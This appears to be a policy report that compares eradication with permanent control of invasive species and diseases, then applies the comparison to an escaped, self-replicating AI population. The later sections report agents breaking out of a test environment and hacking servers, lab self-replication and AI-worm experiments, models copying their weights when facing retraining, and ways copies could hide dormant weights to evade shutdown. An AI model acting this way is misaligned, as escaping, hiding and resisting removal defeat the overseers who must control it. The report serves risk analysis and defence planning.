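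In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett (2004) argued that very heavy permanent control of a disease is never the best policy if eradication is feasible. Suppose that vaccinating 80% of children everywhere would eradicate a disease, and that every country already vaccinates 78%. Staying at 78% for ever makes no sense, because vaccinating slightly more children for a few years would end the whole cost. In *Optimal disease eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) derived the same result from a dynamic model, in which the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication.

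This argument seems to rule out lamprey control, in which crews keep the population more than 90% below its natural size at considerable expense. They probably do this because lampricide can't reach every larva, so eradication isn't yet feasible. Heavy suppression also makes sense if the last few lampreys would be disproportionately expensive to kill. In either case, a new method such as genetic control could make continued suppression wasteful.

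Smallpox eradication was such a good investment that the discount rate hardly mattered. Barrett puts international spending on the campaign at about $100 million and the benefits at $1.35 billion a year, a ratio of about 450 to 1 at a discount rate of 3%. Donors paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries, and counting the full cost reduces the ratio to about 150 to 1. A 7% rate reduces it further, to about 64 to 1. At that ratio, even a 2% chance of success would have justified the campaign.

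Barrett expected the world to save $1.5 billion a year once polio vaccination ended, and the campaign was then hoping to stop transmission by about 2005. It missed that date. A 20-year delay cuts the present value of such savings by nearly half at a 3% discount rate and by about three quarters at 7%.

### Why eradication depends on every country

Because eradication takes every country, a government's best choice can depend on what other governments do. Barrett describes four possibilities.

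| Costs and benefits | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Eradication costs the world more than it is worth | Countries control the disease |
| Each country gains from elimination, whatever others do | Every country eliminates it |
| A country gains from elimination only if all others eliminate too | Every country eliminates it, or none does |
| The last country would lose by eliminating, though the world would gain | Eradication fails without payment or enforcement |

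*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, considers the last two the most likely. If each country needs only to know that the others will take part, a credible agreement may be enough. A country that would lose by taking part is much harder to deal with, because WHO can't punish governments that refuse.

Under ordinary control, when one country reduces a disease, its neighbours receive fewer imported cases and have less reason to pay for control themselves. As Epanchin-Niell explains, private landowners are in the same position as governments that cull lionfish. Their neighbours share the benefit but not the cost, so both are likely to do too little.

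Even a country with a strong interest in eradication may hold back in the hope that others will pay. Ending smallpox vaccination saved the United States about $150 million a year, which has a present value of $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. The country could have provided all the international funding itself and still saved far more than it spent, yet the campaign was short of money until Sweden and others gave more. Barrett suggests that the United States expected others to share the cost, and that no domestic group lobbied hard for the benefits because they were spread so widely.

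Rich countries have even less financial reason to pay for eradicating malaria. Most of them no longer spray houses or give their populations antimalarial drugs, so eradication would save them little beyond the cost of treating travellers and watching for outbreaks. They would be paying mainly to help other people, which may be one reason malaria funding rises and falls with aid budgets.

Some funders may want elimination even where it costs more than the most efficient form of control. *Economic evaluation of disease elimination* (Antillon, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to calculate this extra cost and applies it to sleeping sickness in three settings. Funders can then decide openly whether elimination is worth the extra cost.

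### Lamprey and malaria budgets

Siefkes calls lamprey control a 0.5% investment, because its $25 million cost is about 0.5% of the fishery's $5.1 billion annual value. That comparison assumes the whole fishery would disappear without control. Some species would probably survive in smaller numbers, and people who stopped fishing would spend some of their money on other things. But the programme would still be a bargain if it protected only a tenth of the fishery's value, because that tenth is worth about 20 times what the programme costs.

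Malaria control is much more expensive. The world spent roughly $4 billion on it in 2019, less than half of the estimated $8.7 billion a year required by 2030 under WHO's strategy.

Paying $8.7 billion a year forever has a present value of $290 billion at a 3% discount rate and $124 billion at 7%. Suppose that trying to eradicate malaria adds $2 billion a year for 30 years, as the Lancet Commission's figures implied, and has a 30% chance of ending all spending after that. At 3%, the attempt would cost $39 billion and save an expected $36 billion. At 7%, it would cost $25 billion and save an expected $5 billion. These sums exclude the value of preventing malaria deaths, and even a modest chance of preventing them permanently could be worth more than the budget savings at either rate.

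### Global estimates from InvaCost

InvaCost is a database of published estimates of what invasive species cost. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare management spending with damage since 1960. The paper included only costs that had actually occurred and came from sources rated highly reliable.

| Recorded cost, 1960–2020 | Billions of 2017 US dollars |
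|---|---|
| Damage | 1,130.6 |
| All management | 95.3 |
| Management after an invasion | 72.7 |
| Prevention before an invasion | 2.8 |

Damage therefore cost 12 times as much as management, and people spent about 25 times more on managing invaders that had already arrived than on preventing invasions. Cuthbert and colleagues conclude that the world spends too little on management, especially on prevention.

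The case for more prevention is plausible, but the ratio of 12 to 1 doesn't prove that more management would be worth the money. That depends on how much damage the next dollar would prevent. Australia could have spent far more on cane toads in the 1990s without saving many quolls, because nobody had a method that worked across the toads' range. For some other species, recorded damage may be low because people already spend a lot on controlling them.

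Cuthbert and colleagues also estimate that management began an average of 11 years after the first reported damage, and that such delays added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions, nearly as much as all the damage and management costs in their data combined. If so, prompt action could have prevented almost the entire loss, which is hard to believe when people still can't remove many invaders. The 11-year average is also uncertain because it is the gap between published costs, and managers may have started work before anyone published what it cost.

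The underlying data have problems too. Philip Hulme and colleagues tested InvaCost against Benford's law, which says that in many real-world datasets about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Large departures can indicate rounded or unreliable figures. *Study highlights need for increased transparency, precision in estimation of costs* (2023) reports their complaint that the lack of standard methods makes estimates hard to trace and compare. One of the researchers, Danish Ahmed, had also worked on the study by Cuthbert and colleagues.

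Missing data may matter even more, because many countries have invasive species but no published costs. *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) estimated the missing amounts from each species' likely range and each country's economy. Adding these estimates raised the total cost of 162 species since 1960 from $127 billion to $784 billion, with a range of $228 billion to more than $5 trillion. The study first attracted attention for a much larger increase, which Scimex's *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher* gave as 1,600%, but the researchers corrected the figure to 518% in October 2025.

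Another extrapolation, *Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions*, covers 1,419 species and estimates a cost of $10.3 trillion for 1970 to 2020. These estimates are good evidence that invasions are expensive, but they differ too much to be of much use in deciding how much to spend on a particular lake or reef.

### The lamprey staffing cuts of 2025

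As with malaria in Thailand, people are less willing to pay for control once the damage has become rare. Elimination campaigns have the same difficulty, and *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment* warns that a long, expensive final stage can tire funders and lead them to change strategy too soon. Priorities also differ between places. Ethiopia had a mild form of smallpox during the disease's last years, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem there.

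Siefkes presents the case for continued lamprey control under the heading "Victim of Success". In February 2025 the Trump administration fired thousands of probationary federal employees, including 12 lamprey control workers according to FOX 17's *SEA LAMPREY*, or about 14 according to Bridge Michigan. A hiring freeze also stopped the programme from taking on the 25 to 30 seasonal workers it needs each year. Bridge Michigan reported that supporters had been celebrating the recovery of lake trout only months earlier.

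Canada's funding was safe, but lampreys that survive in American streams can attack fish anywhere in the lakes. Greg McClinchey of the Great Lakes Fishery Commission told Inside Climate News that the programme works because it is "border blind".

The government reversed the cuts after a federal judge ruled the mass firings illegal. By 25 March, the programme had permission to rehire three dozen people, according to WCMU (2025). Crews normally start treating rivers in April, and the programme had lost five or six weeks of preparation. McClinchey later told Outdoor News that staffing was recovering, but the programme still had 25 vacant permanent positions when Siefkes gave his presentation.

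Firing the 14 employees would have saved $1.4 million a year if each cost $100,000, while the Commission estimated that the disruption could cost more than $200 million in lost fishing. Some warnings were less convincing. Officials said that skipping a year of treatment would let 4.5 million female lampreys survive and spawn, but the whole adult population was about 2.5 million at its mid-century peak. The figure makes more sense as a count of surviving larvae, many of which would die before they could breed.

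The administration fired probationary workers across the government regardless of how well their programmes were doing, so success probably didn't cause these cuts. But success makes such a mistake easier to make. The effects of a missed lamprey treatment take about two years to appear, so an official can cut the programme and see no harm until after the next budget.

The cost of permanent control should include the risk of a lapse. If each year had a 2% chance of an interruption as costly as the pandemic lapse, estimated at $270 million, the expected loss would be $5.4 million a year, about a fifth of the lamprey budget. The chance of going 50 years without such an interruption would be 36%.

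### Costs that budgets omit

Control can harm other species. Idaho's copper treatments killed tons of fish, and the dams that block lampreys also block native fish. Olson and Roy include these side effects in the cost of control, but agencies rarely have to pay for them. An eradication campaign may do more harm in a year than control does, but permanent control does harm every year, so its total harm can eventually be larger.

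Suppressed populations also continue to do some damage, and how much depends on the species. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* examined five introduced mammals in Japan. Damage costs from Pallas's squirrels, mongooses and masked palm civets were very low until the animals' density passed a threshold, then rose steeply, so keeping these species below the threshold would achieve most of what eradication could. For raccoons and nutria (large, semi-aquatic rodents), costs rose with density from the start and then levelled off, so even a small population would still do appreciable damage.

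Resistance could be the largest omitted cost, because *C*/*r* is calculated as if the same yearly payment will work for ever. Suppose that lampricide stopped working after 50 years, with no replacement, and the fishery then lost $1 billion a year, about a fifth of its value. The present value of that loss would be $7.6 billion at 3% and $485 million at 7%. Even the lower figure is more than the present value of paying for lamprey control for ever at 7%. Researchers may well find another poison before then, but even a 10% chance that they don't would mean an expected loss of almost $50 million in present value at 7%, equal to two years' spending on control. This strongly supports spending more on alternatives to lampricide, whether or not anyone attempts eradication.

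## Whether an escaped AI population could be suppressed without being removed

A rogue AI population would consist of copies of an AI system that run and replicate outside anyone's control. None is known to exist, but in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a company's test environment, and laboratory experiments showed that AI systems can copy themselves from one computer to another. Researchers have begun to plan for an escape without assuming that people could find every copy.

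### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American attributes this to the aggressive pursuit of a cybersecurity test. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents were involved in the attack, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. About 1,200 agents had also begun using a message board, where they sent 70,000 messages in a week and picked up tasks from one another.

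The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the agents' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI could therefore have stopped every agent by shutting down its own machines. This would not work if agents had escaped by copying their weights to computers outside OpenAI's control.

Experts disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI, calls the break-in negligence. These objections matter for deciding whom to blame, but much less for removal, because a copy is just as hard to find whether or not someone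 instructed it to spread.

Better security would help, but perhaps not enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Some AI experts consider this far-fetched, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

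### Copying in the laboratory

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The researchers work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

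| Model | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 9 of 124 |

The headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and refusals were common for some models. Refusals offer little lasting protection, because people can remove an open-weight model's safety training. The success rates have also risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in only 6% of runs.

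Copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. In a separate series of tests, the success rate fell at later steps in a chain, to 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third. At 6%, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable targets to produce one successor on average, so its R would exceed 1 only if it could find and attack more than that before someone removed it.

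It would be difficult to find that many. The researchers told the models where each target was, gave every target an easily exploited flaw and installed no defences. The targets also had powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory.

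Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, tested a whole population in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In each of 15 trials, they released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper reports that it took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses the worm had identified.) Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

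Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, and that surviving copies can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned. Reinvasion of this kind also makes it pointless to clear lampreys from a single Great Lake. But most copies of the worm ran on machines without GPUs and relied on copies of the model elsewhere for their reasoning, so defenders who disabled every machine running the model would stop the rest.

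The worm could also spread unusually easily on this network, because every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and none had active defences. In the main trials, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs to save equipment. They tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a machine's own GPU, and it succeeded in about 69% of attempts. A later review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), notes that ordinary measures such as patching software, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into sections would still block the worm's routes.

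Smaller models could remove the need for expensive GPUs. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices such as television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). A small model got a copy running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

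These results are preliminary. Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*, points out that the tests had weak security and that Anthropic did not build a fully autonomous replicator. An expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but two groups outside the company had already demonstrated replication on larger machines.

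None of this shows that AI systems would try to escape without prompting. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at replication even as success rates on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In other experiments, models tried to copy their weights after researchers led them to expect retraining or replacement. Even without any such tendency, a population could start if a criminal or a government released it deliberately.

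### What a population would need to last

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown by themselves. Air and colleagues draw on this idea and on tests that divide replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting their model weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there.

Getting the weights of a company's best models out of its systems is very difficult, and running them elsewhere may take specialised hardware. The weights of open-weight models are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded fresh weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this.

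If a model's weights are public, someone could restart the population from a download even after defenders had deleted every running copy, just as botnet operators can reinstall a program they have kept. By Dowdle's definitions, deleting every running copy would then be closer to elimination than to eradication. Eradication may be possible only if the model's weights have never been public and the escaped copies left no stored files behind.

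Copies also need computing power, which they could get by breaking into other people's machines or paying for their own. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, told the Associated Press that an agent could rent computers from a cloud provider. The provider might not realise who its customer was, and neither OpenAI nor any other developer could switch the agent off.

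Researchers have tested persistence the least. The Toronto worm ran for a week without human help, but nobody was trying to remove it. Air and colleagues note that copying a model produces signs defenders could notice, such as very large file transfers and unusual GPU use. Legitimate AI work produces similar signs, so a copy might stay hidden for a while in a busy data centre, though it would be easier to notice in an office where nobody had reason to run a large model.

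Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using self-replication as a reason to hold back a release. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect releases.

### Emergency measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research institute, examined what the United States could do at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. He considered only options that could reach the whole world, leaving out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

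| Measure | Intended effect | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power grids | Buildings shield equipment, and other countries might respond with nuclear weapons |
| Stopping the routing of internet traffic | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | The US would need control of nearly all the main network companies, many of them foreign |
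| Disabling the internet's address directory | Devices cannot look up websites by name | Stored records last about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | The busiest connections fail | There are over 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, besides satellites and private networks |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI might defeat them, and they could be hard to remove |
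| "Hunter/killer" AI | Another AI finds and deletes the copies | It might need so much independence that people lost control of it too |

A drastic measure such as an electromagnetic pulse can be poorly suited to the problem. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Nobody could know beforehand how many computers the explosions would destroy. They would probably damage the power grid, which people would need for any further response, while an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover.

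An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but Vermeer notes that each of the three ways of attempting one would only contain the AI. Copies would remain on the disconnected machines, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet. Any copies that survived until the network came back could start spreading again.

Vermeer considers the two software options more promising, though still speculative. Hunter/killer AI might have an important advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the escaped AI had to scavenge. Digital vermin seem less promising. Vermeer compares them to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem, and the history of the cane toad is a good reason to be wary. A built-in off switch would make the vermin easier to remove, but the escaped AI might find and use it.

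RAND also tested how officials might react. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise, run four times, in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Many participants thought current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so confusion about the source could delay action while there were still few copies. The exercise is weak evidence about what would work, because it records what participants believed under assumptions its designers chose.

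### Containment without neutralisation

Vermeer mostly asks whether each tool could work. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out the order in which people might use them. He reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement on many points is not independent confirmation.

His plan starts with containment, which means stopping the AI from operating freely without necessarily deleting it. People do this by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The mildest measures isolate a single facility. Stronger ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most extreme cut power to whole regions, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

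The next step, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, is meant to eliminate the AI before anyone lifts these restrictions, because otherwise the danger would return at nearly its old size. The final step is recovery, when people restore services and institutions. He thinks recovery could begin with containment alone, but would be easier and more likely to succeed if nothing of the AI remained.

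He sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have become established.

| | Little established | Widely established |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | "Nuisance rogue", which poses no serious containment problem | "ARA swarm", many modest agents spread over cloud computers and consumer devices |
| **More capable** | A recent escapee that still depends on computers people can identify | "Rogue AI", which is sophisticated and actively resists control |

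The swarm of agents capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) most closely resembles the earlier cases in this report. Each agent is fairly unsophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere, copy themselves and change how they avoid detection. Shutting down data centres might barely affect them if they ran on household devices. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this problem, noting that his middle level of containment assumes the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach.

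Hidden copies make neutralisation especially difficult. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that, before people contain it, stores its weights on many consumer devices, along with a simple program that restarts it when the restrictions end. The restarted system would know why the previous attempt had failed. He admits it might run very slowly, and no experiment has tested the idea.

His only certain method is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. People might restore electricity, for example, but keep computer networks disconnected. He says this would ensure neutralisation, but the AI would still exist, so the method amounts to permanent containment. It would be much more burdensome than trapping lampreys. Replacing all the affected computers and network equipment would give people nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts they would do it unless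 the damage had already been close to existential.

Containment would be harder to sustain if the AI stayed quiet. Gruetzemacher expects that it would probably hide and that people would then be tempted to reconnect their networks, much as Thailand's donors lost interest in malaria. The temptation to relax would be far stronger than with malaria, because everyone would feel the loss of the internet every day.

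### How far the comparison holds

*How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) proposes invasive species as a way to understand the risks of an AI escape. The two main rules for eradicating invasive species also apply to escaped AI, so defenders would have to put every copy at risk and remove copies faster than new ones appear.

The most obvious difference is speed. Zhou and Freeman thought a population on household devices might double in a matter of days, which they considered slow. If it doubled every five days, defenders would have to remove half of all copies every five days to hold it steady. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If defenders removed half the copies every ten days, the population would still double every ten days, and 100 copies would become more than 100,000 in about 100 days. Household devices would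 probably be slower to clean. Infections with the Conficker worm took about 18 months to halve, although this figure includes some machines that caught it during that time.

Warning times would be much shorter too. If defenders noticed a resurgence only at 1% of the population's old size, they would have about 33 days before it returned in full, whereas lamprey managers had about two years before the missed treatments of 2020 had their full effect. Growth would slow as the machines that were easiest to take over ran out, as it did in the Toronto experiment, but a response that took months of meetings would still come too late.

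The type of computer the AI needs could matter more than its speed. Lamprey control works partly because larvae live in a small share of the streams, where crews can find and poison them. A model that needs a data-centre GPU would also be limited in where it could run, and the owners of such machines can monitor them and cut their power. Guan and colleagues say suitable GPUs have shipped in the millions, so suppression would still be a large job, but a feasible one for governments and cloud companies working together. If the AI could run on television boxes, the job would be more like removing mussels from every lake, because defenders would have to reach devices whose owners may not know how to update them.

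Clearing an invader from a lake can kill tons of fish, whereas defenders can disconnect an infected computer, erase it and restore it from a clean copy. They can also protect millions of machines at once with a software update, but an update closes only the flaws it was written for. In the Toronto trials, the worm also exploited flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, so updates would have to arrive quickly. Many computers still lacked the relevant Windows update when Conficker was spreading.

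Dormancy is a greater problem for eradication than for suppression. Mussels can close their shells for weeks to avoid a chemical, but they eventually have to open them. An AI's stored weights can last for years on a disconnected drive and give off no signal, so no search could prove that the last copy was gone. A copy that is switched off cannot attack anything, so suppression only requires catching it soon after it restarts. That would require permanent monitoring, much like the surveillance that malaria-free countries maintain for imported cases.

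AI agents could also adapt much faster than lampreys, which may need decades to evolve resistance to the poison used against them. Copies of the Toronto worm shared useful information during a single week, and the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get round security controls. However, defenders can detect or block messages between copies, and the copies cannot learn from one another without them.

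The strongest argument for lasting suppression is that the escaped population would fall behind the defenders. It would have to take or buy its computing power, while defenders could use the newest AI systems and much larger data centres. Lamprey control has no similar prospect of getting easier each year. An old escaped model might eventually be as manageable as an old computer worm, which persists but rarely does serious harm.

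But if the population could replace its weights with newer open ones, it would improve as open models did. On Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, one of the stronger company models from a few months earlier. Defenders would then need to stay ahead of the best public models and install their defences on ordinary devices as well as in well-protected companies. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, as Air and colleagues report from METR's research, a defence that worked one year might be inadequate the next.

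Even a small remaining population could be dangerous. Managers can estimate a tolerable number of lionfish for a reef, but the tolerable number of AI agents would depend on what the agents could do. One capable agent with access to a power grid might be too dangerous to tolerate, even if a thousand that could do little except steal computing power were tolerable. Defenders would therefore have to set limits on what the surviving copies could reach and do, as well as on how many there were.

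Suppression without removal is thus most plausible for an ARA swarm, particularly one that still needs expensive GPUs. The earlier cases offer much less guidance about Gruetzemacher's most capable rogue AI, because lampreys and toads never tried to deceive the people controlling them or disable their equipment. An AI that could do either might use a period of successful suppression to prepare for a second escape.

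## Whether a suppressed AI population counts as recoverable

Keeping an escaped AI population small forever without eliminating it might count as recovery if recovery means getting ordinary life back or keeping the ability to change course, but not if it means deleting every copy. How long the recovery lasted would depend on whether the danger shrank over time and on how much people had to give up to keep the population small.

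### Why the label matters

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the idea that some failures allow no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people must align AI (make it pursue the goals its developers intend) on the "first critical try". A try is critical when the AI is intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if unaligned, leaving nobody to try again. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from lacking them.

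The argument therefore applies only to failures that rule out another attempt. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacked. An escaped AI too weak to do this could still cause great damage, but people would survive to build the next one differently.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a more exact test in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He focuses on the first point at which AI has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He also points out that having only one chance is not alarming in itself, since an unrecoverable outcome can still be very unlikely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

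An AI population that people can suppress does not have a decisive advantage, at least for now. But Carlsmith describes how separate failures could add up to such an advantage. An AI escapes from a laboratory and begins copying itself in one country, and later an unrelated AI does the same in another. If this happens often enough, and people fail to notice, contain and correct the escapes, they could end up disempowered even though the AIs never cooperated. People who suppressed each population without removing it would get another attempt, but the earlier populations would still exist when they made it.

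The label also affects planning. Gruetzemacher reserves his response plans for incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost, and recommends only prevention where they could not. A government that wrongly classed a suppressible population as impossible to control might have no plan for suppressing it. The opposite mistake could make developers too relaxed about irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

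### Existing definitions

Philosophers who study existential catastrophes define them by what people permanently lose. Nick Bostrom counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it ends intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroys that life's potential for a desirable future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where potential means the range of futures still open to people.

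Both definitions include futures in which people survive. Ord's examples are a collapse of civilisation that people can never reverse and a dystopia they can never escape, and he also includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains. A few surviving copies of an AI would not in themselves be such a catastrophe, but they would become one if they eventually took over or if suppressing them ruled out most of the futures worth having.

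Definitions of losing control of AI focus on whether people can regain it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, gives the most widely reviewed definition. As Gruetzemacher quotes it, the definition covers AI that nobody controls any longer and over which regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It is unclear which of these would describe a suppressed population, because people could not regain control of every copy but might have regained control, at great cost, of everything the copies had threatened. Gruetzemacher adds that the "impossible" case need not end in extinction, and could instead leave people permanently marginalised or living in a dystopia.

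Other definitions differ on whether a loss of control can ever end. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, refers to having "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The playbook proposes grading incidents by severity, which is how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt.

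| Grade | Severity and persistence | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Both low | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | High severity, low persistence | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain |
| Strict loss of control | Both high | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction |

The summary in the middle column is from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). It names every combination except low severity with high persistence, which is where a successfully suppressed AI population would belong. Stix and colleagues could reply that their scale measures the persistence of the harm, so a population that has been stopped from doing harm is no longer persistent. That is reasonable while the suppression works, but it makes the grade depend on future effort as well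 as on what has happened.

### Four tests of recovery

People who disagree about whether an outcome is recoverable may be applying different tests.

| Test | What has to be true | Would suppression pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Every copy is gone | No |
| Daily life | People live and work much as they did before | Yes, if the control measures are light |
| Choice | People can still decide how to respond and correct their mistakes | Yes, if institutions still work and no important option has closed for good |
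| Shrinking danger | The yearly risk of losing control falls towards zero quickly enough | Only if defences improve faster than the copies do |

Suppression fails the removal test by definition. Even if a campaign deleted every copy, nobody could prove that it had passed. The test is useful because an outcome that passes it needs no further work against that population. But it is stricter than the standard of recovery most people use. By that test, the Great Lakes have not recovered at all from the sea lamprey after almost seventy years of control, although managers declared Lake Superior's lake trout "fully restored" in 2024.

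The daily-life test is closer to what most people would mean. The Conficker outbreak passed it, since the worm infected machines for years after most people had stopped thinking about it. A suppressed AI population could pass too if suppressing it required only better security and some monitoring of data centres. The test's weakness is that life can look normal while the danger grows. Sri Lanka would have passed it in 1963, a few years before its malaria epidemic.

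The choice test best fits Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which are about which futures remain open. It also fits Yudkowsky's argument, which is about whether anyone can try again. Gruetzemacher judges a recovery partly in this way, writing that restoring infrastructure would not be enough if it ruled out future options or concentrated power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats a loss of control as potentially recoverable, but only if people have systems at every important level that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. The paper puts more emphasis on preserving human control over what people need to survive and flourish than on constraining the AI. Australian conservationists took a similar approach when they stopped trying to remove cane toads and began protecting the toads' victims.

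Cane toads cannot disable the agencies that manage them, so the biological cases pass the choice test almost automatically. An AI, however, might attack the systems people would use to correct a mistake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* describes AI that resists correction as much harder to recover from than AI that merely behaves unpredictably. A population of simple agents that steal computing power would probably leave people's choices intact, but a much smaller population that could manipulate elections or disable security systems might not.

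The shrinking-danger test covers the future, since a population that leaves people free to choose today could still have a good chance of escaping control eventually. It seems right to call an outcome recoverable, even though copies survive, if it passes both this test and the choice test. If it passes only the choice test, people have recovered for now, but the outcome could still become unrecoverable.

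### Beginning recovery under containment

Gruetzemacher holds that recovery can begin under containment, and he also warns that lifting the measures too early "essentially resets the clock". Both claims can be true, because a recovery can begin while it still depends on the measures that made it possible. But it can then go only as far as those measures allow. People could restore almost everything else if they only had to watch data centres and install security updates promptly, but very little if they had to keep computer networks disconnected.

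People could also lift restrictions gradually. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" so they can be checked before returning to normal use. Authorities could reconnect one region, watch for copies of the AI, and isolate the region again if any appeared. This would work fairly well against simple agents that spread whenever they can. A more capable AI could stay dormant until every region was back online, so finding no copies during a trial would be only weak evidence that it was gone.

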